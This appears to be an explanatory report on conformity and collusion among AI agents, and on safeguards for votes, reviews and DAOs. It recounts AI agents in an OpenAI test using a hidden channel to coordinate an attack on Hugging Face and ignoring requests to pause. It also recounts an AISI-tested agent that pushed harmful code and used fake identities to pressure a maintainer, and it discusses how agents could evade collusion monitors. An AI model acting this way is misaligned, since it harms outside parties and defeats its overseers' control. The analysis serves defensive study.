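where β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. With β = 3, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, it does so only 55% of the time, and the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

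Unanimity requires a stronger majority force, at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models the force also weakens as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. These models are now old, and the limit rose steeply with ability, so current models may well reach unanimity in much larger groups.

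The researchers compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships. The comparison is weak because reading a list of votes and copying the more popular option is far easier than maintaining 150 relationships, and crowds of thousands can do it too.

### How conformity helps a small bloc

Suppose ten agents out of 100 always choose A, and the other 90 start at random and then follow the formula with β = 3. If everyone voted only once, A would win about 85% of the time, by Penrose's calculation. Repeated rounds of conformity would raise that to about 91%, by a rough calculation from the formula.

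The bigger change is in the margin. A typical win in the single vote would be 55 to 45, so everyone could see that the group was divided. After the agents have watched one another, nearly all 100 support A, even though the 90 outside the coalition have no shared aim and do not know it exists. No one could tell from the final count that the agents had originally disagreed or that ten votes had tipped the outcome. Anyone who takes near-unanimity as strong evidence, as the panel's aggregator sometimes did, would be badly misled.

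A follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions that the models had opinions about, and added a term for the model's own leaning to the formula. When the majority force is strong and the leaning is weak, a group can settle on and stay with the option that its members would not have chosen from an even start. For Gemma 3 27B, this was possible for more than 60% of the pairs.

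The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their position, and later removed them. On one contested social question, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 ordinary ones to the other side, and the ordinary agents stayed there after the stubborn ones left. The paper's summary says that small numbers of adversaries can do this, but 35 out of 85 is 41% of the group. On renewable energy, where the model leaned strongly to one side, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on 50 ordinary ones. "Misaligned" in the paper's title means contrary to the group's usual leaning, which is not necessarily harmful.

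Although a strong leaning therefore protects a group, knowing the right answer may not. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on another study by members of the same team, who asked models to judge which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right when they answered alone, but began giving wrong answers when the prompt said that other participants had done so. They conformed more when the prompt described those participants as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. A few agents with impressive titles might therefore influence a group more than their number suggests.

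Majority-following counts as similar behaviour on the scale of evidence. It resembles tacit collusion, but the agents gain nothing from agreeing, and agreement serves no goal of theirs. It also depends on the agents seeing one another's choices before they vote. A secret ballot would remove that influence, although copies of one model might still lean the same way.

### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test worked together, although the company had meant them to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal service intended for another purpose. They shared discoveries, divided up work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

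Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the channel between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

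The agents behaved like a coalition in several ways. While it was active, one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. But agents also interfered with one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

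Agents also treated what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. Anderson cites a record in which an agent gives "peers doing it" as its justification for continuing the attack. OpenAI found that messages from other agents influenced what an agent did next, including when the agent had already noted that the action might be unauthorised.

More than 90% of the agents active on the channel during the main attack joined in. That figure overstates how persuasive the group was, because most agents that found the channel were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of the total.

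The conditions were also unusual. Most of the activity came from a very persistent research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and the company had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. Many of the tasks may have had no solution.

This is the strongest evidence so far of unprompted coordination, but the agents had no vote or other group decision to influence. They were trying to get passing marks from an automated grader, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

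### False support for a code change

The other incident more closely resembles corrupt peer review. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could solve a difficult security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real, publicly used software project. The agent then created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

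A maintainer deciding whether to accept a stranger's code is much like an editor deciding whether to accept a paper. Both give weight to outsiders who seem to have no stake in the result. Here, the agent that wrote the code was posing as all the apparent supporters, so they were Sybil identities and not a coalition. The extra accounts could put pressure on the maintainer but could not approve anything themselves, so there was also no vote to capture. If the project had automatically accepted code after three favourable reviews from any accounts, the same behaviour might have succeeded.

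In a more modest case of cooperation, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Many of the 19 were steps in one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate decisions to deceive someone.

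As in the OpenAI test, the conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in them made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. When AISI first reported the incident in August, it could not say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

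### Four explanations

Pressure from difficult tasks played a part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. Anderson similarly expects agents with ambitious goals to seek allies because they are more likely to get stuck working alone.

Task pressure better explains why an agent would look for help than why other agents would give it. It also doesn't fully explain the AISI incident, in which some agents went beyond the limits of the test even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

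Learned deference could fill that gap. Developers now train some models to work in teams, where a lead agent assigns work and others carry it out. An agent trained this way may also accept assignments from agents that have no authority over it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of such training, and it found that severe cases became more common during one training run. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help peers. These observations fit the explanation well, but OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model without teamwork, which would be a much stronger test.

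Deference also has limits. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents that shared a project but had slightly different goals often tried to stop one another, sometimes by sabotage. They all ran on Claude models, so sharing a developer was not enough to make them allies. Whether agents help or fight one another seems to depend heavily on whether their goals are compatible.

Shared training may explain why so many agents behaved the same way so quickly. Copies of a model will tend to try the same ways around an obstacle and to understand one another's messages easily. Researchers could test how much the messages added by giving the same tasks to agents that cannot communicate. If those agents attacked outside systems about as often, similarity would explain most of the behaviour, though not all of it, because some agents changed what they were doing after reading a message.

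Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out. Models are trained on many stories about machines that band together, and the OpenAI agents sometimes called themselves a swarm. An agent that thinks a security test is a game may also play the attacker. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, which suggests that most did not see it as a harmless exercise. Whether the agents were role-playing makes little difference to a company whose systems they break into, but it matters more for prediction, because an agent that was acting out a security story might behave quite differently as a reviewer or voter.

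Task pressure and learned deference explain most of the behavior in the records. If that is right, ordinary voting and reviewing should carry less risk than these tests did, because an agent can nearly always cast a vote or finish a review without help. The risk would rise if an agent's owner rewarded it only for getting a paper accepted or a proposal passed. The agent might then be unable to succeed honestly, and other agents could help it.

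### Stopping the spread

In laboratory tests, simple measures have often stopped one agent's bad behaviour from spreading to others. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found such spread easy to prevent for now. He adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, which would make the result too optimistic.

Nakamura and colleagues tested two measures against instructed coalitions. The first gave the agents a reliable record of each participant's availability. The share that accepted a false claim about it fell from eight out of 40 to none, although the colluders kept repeating the claim. The second had a language model read the private channel and report any coordination to the whole group, which cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 points to 0.42. But the monitor flagged every private agreement about who would do what, so it would also expose agents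 that were only trying to avoid duplicate work.

The researchers could use both measures because they had built the private channel themselves and knew which claims were false. OpenAI had neither advantage. In early July, it cleared an earlier version of its agents' message board while repairing the service that the agents had overloaded, but it did not realise the board's significance. Agents in the next round of tests had set up a new board by 8 July.

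## Which safeguards work across different kinds of decision?

OpenAI could have shut down every agent on that message board, because it ran them all. A conference, a DAO or a rating site can't shut down agents that other people run. It can only decide who takes part, how their votes count and what happens to those who cheat. The evidence for such rules is mostly mathematical or comes from human cartels. Researchers have tried few of them on coalitions of AI agents.

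### Who gets a vote

The easiest way to assemble a bloc is to open many accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research proved that a network without a central authority cannot prevent this, except under unrealistic assumptions. If the network makes each newcomer solve a computing puzzle, the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so someone with 100 times that machine's power can enter under 100 names. If newcomers solve the puzzle at different times, even an ordinary machine can enter repeatedly under new names. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help much either. If three members can admit a newcomer, anyone who controls three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

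The remaining safeguard is a central authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method of ensuring this. In practice, someone has to check people by hand or in person, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Proof of personhood applies the idea to human beings by limiting each person to one credential, however many agents they run. On Moltbook, which has 1.5 million agents, a bloc of about 1,200 would win a vote 84% of the time if everyone else chose at random, and one person can run that many. If each of the 17,000 known owners had one vote instead, the bloc would need about 130 owners for the same chance of winning.

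Reid and colleagues note that existing checks often rely on identity documents, phone numbers or payment cards, and are hard to scale. They also exclude people who lack these things and create a record of who took part. A credential shows only that a person exists, so someone who rents theirs to a stranger still passes the check. Companies need a different check, on who ultimately owns them, because one person can legally own several companies.

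A group that admits AI agents can also require owners to register each one and answer for what it does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends giving every agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity that can be traced to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. For voting, tracing an agent to its supervising agent is enough only if the supervising agent can be traced to someone who can pay a fine.

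The infrastructure for this is immature. *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final form. One standard it describes, ERC-8004, sets up registries of agents' identities and reputations, but a registry alone does not stop one owner from registering many agents. Reid and colleagues add that no widely trusted body issues agent credentials, a gap they compare to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving out free security certificates.

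### Caps on owners, models and providers

Once a group knows who owns each agent, it can limit the share of votes that any one owner, model or provider may control. If no provider's models can cast more than 10% of the votes, at least six providers' models must vote the same way to form a majority. Limiting each model's share also limits blocs that form because similar agents vote alike.

Whether a cap on each voter's share works depends on what the share is measured against. BonkDAO's attacker held about 1% of all tokens but cast 99.9% of the votes, so a cap of 10% of all tokens would have made no difference. A cap of 10% of the votes cast would have worked, but a vote needs at least ten voters to meet that cap. BonkDAO's vote had fewer, so BonkDAO would have had to void it, as it would for a missed quorum.

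Caps on providers are also limited by the small number of leading providers. A group that accepts models from only three providers cannot set the cap below a third. The studies of mixed-model panels found that models from different companies share many mistakes, so six providers may amount to far fewer than six independent judgements. An owner can also misreport which model an agent runs.

Caps also give owners a reason to use fake (Sybil) identities. When each token carries one vote, an owner gains no votes by splitting tokens among 100 accounts, so DAOs that count tokens are already safe from fake identities. A cap on each owner makes buying control harder, but only if the group can tell owners apart.

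### Separate owners who agree

Five of nine companies can agree how to vote even if an identity check has established that all nine are separate. A cap on votes per company cannot stop them either, because each casts only its own vote.

Checks still make such a pact harder to hide. If each of 20 owners has an independent 5% chance of telling an outsider, the pact stays secret only 36% of the time, whereas one owner with 20 accounts doesn't have to trust anybody. The checks help less if the owners' AI agents made the deal, because the owners may not know about it.

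### Ballots that voters cannot sell

Another approach is to let owners make deals but prevent them from checking whether anyone kept them. Public votes, which are common in DAOs, give a vote buyer proof that the seller voted as agreed. Voting in a private polling booth prevents this. An electronic voting system must both hide the vote and leave the voter with no convincing record of it to show the buyer.

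Vitalik Buterin proposed one such design in 2019, called Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure. Voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator and can secretly replace the key that makes their votes valid. A voter can then show a vote buyer a vote that looks right but no longer counts. The coordinator publishes a mathematical proof that the count is correct without revealing individual votes. The coordinator cannot falsify the result but can read the votes, so a corrupt one could still help a buyer.

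Secret ballots stop bought votes and pacts that need enforcement, but not voters who sincerely want the same outcome. They are also weaker in small groups, where a result of nine to zero reveals how everyone voted. A buyer can also pay for the result instead of for individual votes. This kind of bribe works badly in a large electorate, because each bribed voter can vote honestly and hope the others deliver. It works better in a committee of nine, where one missing vote may lose all of them the payment.

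AI agents make voting receipts harder to eliminate. An owner needs to know how their agent voted, and evidence that satisfies the owner may also satisfy a vote buyer. *Toward Web 4.0* includes hardware attestations, which can show which program a machine ran, among the possible proofs that an agent acted correctly. These attestations help auditors, but they could also assure an ally that an agent will keep its promise, even if the ally never sees the ballot.

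Secrecy also removes the kind of evidence people used to reconstruct the BonkDAO attack and test Community Notes. Idowu and colleagues describe the same tension in markets, where openness helps expose corruption but also lets cartel members check on one another. When container shipping companies used public announcements to signal price rises, the European Commission had them stop publishing their non-binding plans.

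A group can compromise by hiding votes from participants but letting an independent auditor see them. It then has to protect the auditor from bribery, and members have to trust a check they cannot repeat.

Hiding votes only until everyone has voted is much easier than hiding them permanently. Reid and colleagues recommend this for groups of agents that pool their opinions, along with varying the order in which they contribute. Hiding the votes stops agents from copying one another and requires almost no extra work. But if the votes become public afterwards, someone buying votes can still check how each agent voted.

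### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, v votes cost v² credits, so the first vote costs one credit, the second three and the third five. Members typically receive equal budgets of credits to spend across many decisions.

The square has a particular purpose. Suppose a vote is worth u credits to someone. Buying v votes gives them a net benefit of

uv − v²

which is highest when v = u/2. Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes, and the total reflects how strongly people feel as well as how many they are. This is an idealised calculation, since it assumes that people know what a vote is worth and that each acts alone.

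Quadratic voting, in which V votes cost V² credits, is very vulnerable when voters coordinate. One person pays 100 credits for 10 votes, but ten accounts that buy one vote each pay only 10 credits in total. In general, N accounts that share the purchase equally pay V²/N credits for V votes.

| Accounts | Cost of 10 votes | Votes for 100 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 credits | 10 |
| 2 | 50 credits | 14.1 |
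| 5 | 20 credits | 22.4 |
| 10 | 10 credits | 31.6 |

Proof of personhood would stop one person from opening ten accounts to get a discount under quadratic voting, but ten real people can get the same discount by trading votes. Someone who cares about one decision can ask nine indifferent acquaintances to spend a credit each, then return the favour on other decisions. Everyone gains except the people outside the arrangement. Finding partners for such trades takes people time, but AI agents that negotiate for their owners could do it continuously. Quadratic voting makes it harder for a rich buyer to capture a decision, but a well-organised group still can, so it suits groups that can verify their members and have some other protection against vote trading.

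### Discounting coordinated support

If a group knew that the ten accounts were working together, it could treat them as one voter, and their ten credits would buy √10 votes, or about 3.2, instead of 10. Usually it doesn't know, so some rules estimate coordination from past behaviour. In 2019 Buterin proposed such a rule for a fund that tops up donations. The more often two donors support the same projects, the less extra money they earn for a project. X's scoring of notes has a similar effect, because support from raters with the same viewpoint counts for little.

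These rules don't require anyone to prove who owns an account or who talked to whom, so they can reduce the influence of Sybil identities, cartels and agents that are merely alike, which none of the other measures does. X's system is the best evidence that such a rule can run at scale, although the simulations and campaigns against it show that coordinated raters can still remove good notes.

Safeguards that reduce the influence of people who vote alike need a long voting record, so they work poorly for new members and one-off decisions. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may add noise to their behaviour to hide that they are acting together. Honest people also lose influence when strangers happen to vote like them.

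### Penalties and confessions

Human cartels face fines, exclusion from contracts and sometimes prison. A penalty deters a colluder who weighs risk against gain if the penalty is larger than the gain divided by the chance of being caught. With a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 100.

But if the owner of an excluded agent can enter an altered copy for a cost of 1, the real penalty is only 1. The penalty therefore has to fall on the owner, for example through a ban on all the owner's agents or the loss of a deposit paid on entry. A deposit of more than 100 would restore the deterrent in this example, but it would also keep out honest members who can't afford it.

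Whether an agent itself responds to penalties depends on how it learned. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation of pricing agents that learn by trial and error, in which collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for high prices rose. A language model in use does not usually learn from each fine, and its only information about the penalty may be a sentence in its instructions. In the simulated conferences, ring members marked down outsiders despite the threat of suspension. But the chance of an audit was just 1%, so that result does not show that penalties have no effect on language models.

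Idowu and colleagues object that penalties can be unfair to organisations whose agents developed collusive behaviour that nobody programmed. This is a good reason to warn organisations before a first fine, but a weaker reason to exempt them altogether, because only they can readily replace or retrain their agents.

Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel whose other members paid €2.93 billion.

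Suppose each of two colluders gains 10 if neither reports, loses 100 if the other reports, and gets nothing by reporting first. If r is the chance that the other reports, staying silent pays only when

10(1 − r) > 100r

which means r must be below about 9%. A little distrust is enough to break the pact.

This carries over well to the companies that own agents, because a company that finds signs of collusion in its agents' records has something to report and a reason to report it quickly. It carries over less well to the agents themselves. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned to collude without any internal notion of collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess. An agent that expects a copy of the same model to make the same choice will also see little risk in staying silent, because r is then close to zero.

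Rewards for reporting also invite abuse. Agents might accuse rivals falsely, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the money. A group can remove the profit from staged confessions by never paying a confessor more than it collects from the rest of the ring. False accusations are harder to deal with because someone has to check each one. Idowu and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether leniency would break up a coalition of language models.

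### Monitoring and separate roles

Idowu and colleagues recommend recording agents' messages, actions and changes to memory, and choosing some audits at random so that agents cannot predict them. Random audits suit decisions that recur often. If a conference audits 5% of its reviews, a ring that writes 50 dishonest ones has about an 8% chance of escaping every audit. A 5% chance of an audit provides very little protection for a single vote on a DAO's treasury, so someone should examine every such proposal.

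This calculation assumes that an auditor can recognise collusion. Idowu and colleagues say the fundamental difficulty of monitoring is distinguishing collusion from mere similarity. Reid and colleagues warn developers that training an agent to avoid whatever the monitor flags may teach it to collude in less visible ways.

Monitoring also works better when the people who run the agents do not decide what counts as suspicious. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating developers, operators, auditors and rule-makers. The same principle applies to the steps of a decision. At Token of Power, one attacker could propose, approve and execute a change in a single transaction. Separating these roles makes decisions slower and requires more people. If AI agents do the auditing, the group also has to consider whether the audited agents could manipulate the auditors.

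Some safeguards undermine others. Regularly changing agents' names and partners makes pacts harder to maintain, but penalties and leniency require a lasting identity. A group could give each agent a changing public name and a permanent one that only the auditor sees. Limiting private messages removes a way to collude, but may also remove the channel an agent or its owner could use to report others.

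### What the Australian and Singaporean guidance asks

Reid and colleagues and Singapore's framework both address organisations that deploy agents, rather than bodies that run votes or peer review. Reid and colleagues present a range of controls and leave the choice to the deployer. Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

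In the Australian study, the choice of safeguards depends on how much authority the deployer has. An organisation that runs all the agents itself can give them different models and hide their votes from one another. When agents belong to several organisations, the study proposes a shared agreement that requires each organisation to monitor its agents and share the data. Reid and colleagues give a good reason to make this compulsory. Organisations benefit when their agents collude successfully, so they have little incentive to look for collusion. In open environments with no shared agreement, a deployer should treat every unfamiliar agent as potentially hostile.

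IMDA lists collusion among the risks of systems with several agents and notes that agents can collude without being told to. It asks deployers to keep a central register of their agents and to give each one only the permissions its task requires, never more than the person who authorises it has. It prefers limits built into the software to limits written in a prompt. For example, an agent that the software blocks from voting on treasury transfers is safer than one whose prompt tells it not to.

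A DAO or conference could make much of this advice a condition of entry. For instance, it could admit only agents with a registered owner and require that owner to keep records for an auditor. Such rules would mainly stop hidden common ownership and make other collusion easier to investigate. Neither document reports testing whether these conditions reduce collusion in votes or reviews.

### Human review of consequential votes

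The case for human review is strongest when a vote is hard to reverse. An owner who sees a suspicious transfer can stop their agent from approving it, whatever argument persuaded the agent. If several owners review their agents' votes, a coalition has to deceive the owners as well as the agents. But human review does not help when the owners are colluding.

The time needed for review depends on how carefully people look. Suppose a fund votes at 3,000 company meetings, each with ten questions. Five minutes per question adds up to 2,500 hours a year, which a large fund can easily staff. But people can rarely study a recommendation in five minutes, though they can approve it. An hour per question would take 30,000 hours a year, or about 17 people working full time. A volunteer who belongs to several DAOs may not have time for even the shorter review.

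Most votes therefore need sorting. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorts requests to its IT department by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles 60% of the requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and does not touch the remaining 10%. Similarly, a DAO could let agents vote on routine payments but reserve large transfers and changes to the voting rules for people.

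Reviewers can also start approving everything out of habit. IMDA suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. But a low rate of overruling is hard to interpret. If ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrules only those ten, while a reviewer who approves everything overrules none and is still right 99% of the time.

Reid and colleagues propose a better test, which is to insert recommendations known to be wrong. If the queue contains 20 of these, a reviewer who approves everything will miss all 20. The organisation must keep the wrong recommendations out of the real vote. The study also suggests limiting each reviewer's workload and leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

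Someone also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. IMDA recommends blocking the agent's action by default. That is sensible for most actions, but blocking a voting agent makes it abstain, and mass abstention let BonkDAO's attacker win. For proposals that are hard to reverse, voting against by default is usually safer, unless votes against the proposal would help it reach its quorum. An execution delay would give absent reviewers more time.

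### Legitimate minorities

The most serious objection to many of these measures is that they may silence people who have every right to act together. Unlike a majority, which can often win without coordinating, a minority usually has to organise, and that can look much like collusion.

Suppose three small companies on the committee of nine depend on the same feature and always vote to protect it. A rule that discounts coordinated support might count them as one voter. If the other six vote differently from one another and keep their full weight, the three companies' share of the vote falls from a third to a seventh. They lose influence because they share an interest, even though they have deceived nobody.

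Whether the discount is fair depends on the purpose of the vote. If the committee is trying to find out whether a change is faulty, three agents that always make the same mistakes provide little more information than one, so counting them as one is reasonable. If it is deciding whose needs the software should serve, three companies with the same need are still separate companies, and a discount takes votes away from them for agreeing with each other.

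Reviewers in a small research field may support one another's papers because they are trading favours, or because they are the only people who understand the work. A rule that discounts their shared view could keep an unpopular but correct idea out of a conference. Assigning reviewers at random can also hurt the field, by sending its papers to people who know little about the subject.

Identity checks can harm minorities too. A member who criticises a powerful company may need to stay anonymous, and a public register of owners would expose them. An auditor could hold the names privately, but the people most at risk from exposure may have little reason to trust the auditor.

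A group can reduce these harms by penalising specific conduct, such as false identities, hidden ownership and payments for votes, while allowing declared alliances. The trade association from the earlier example could then campaign and vote as a bloc without penalty. Anyone a detector flags should be able to see the evidence and answer it before losing their vote. These rules don't cover agents that have learned to trade approvals without any message, payment or hidden owner. Stopping them would mean acting on voting patterns alone, which an honest minority can also produce.
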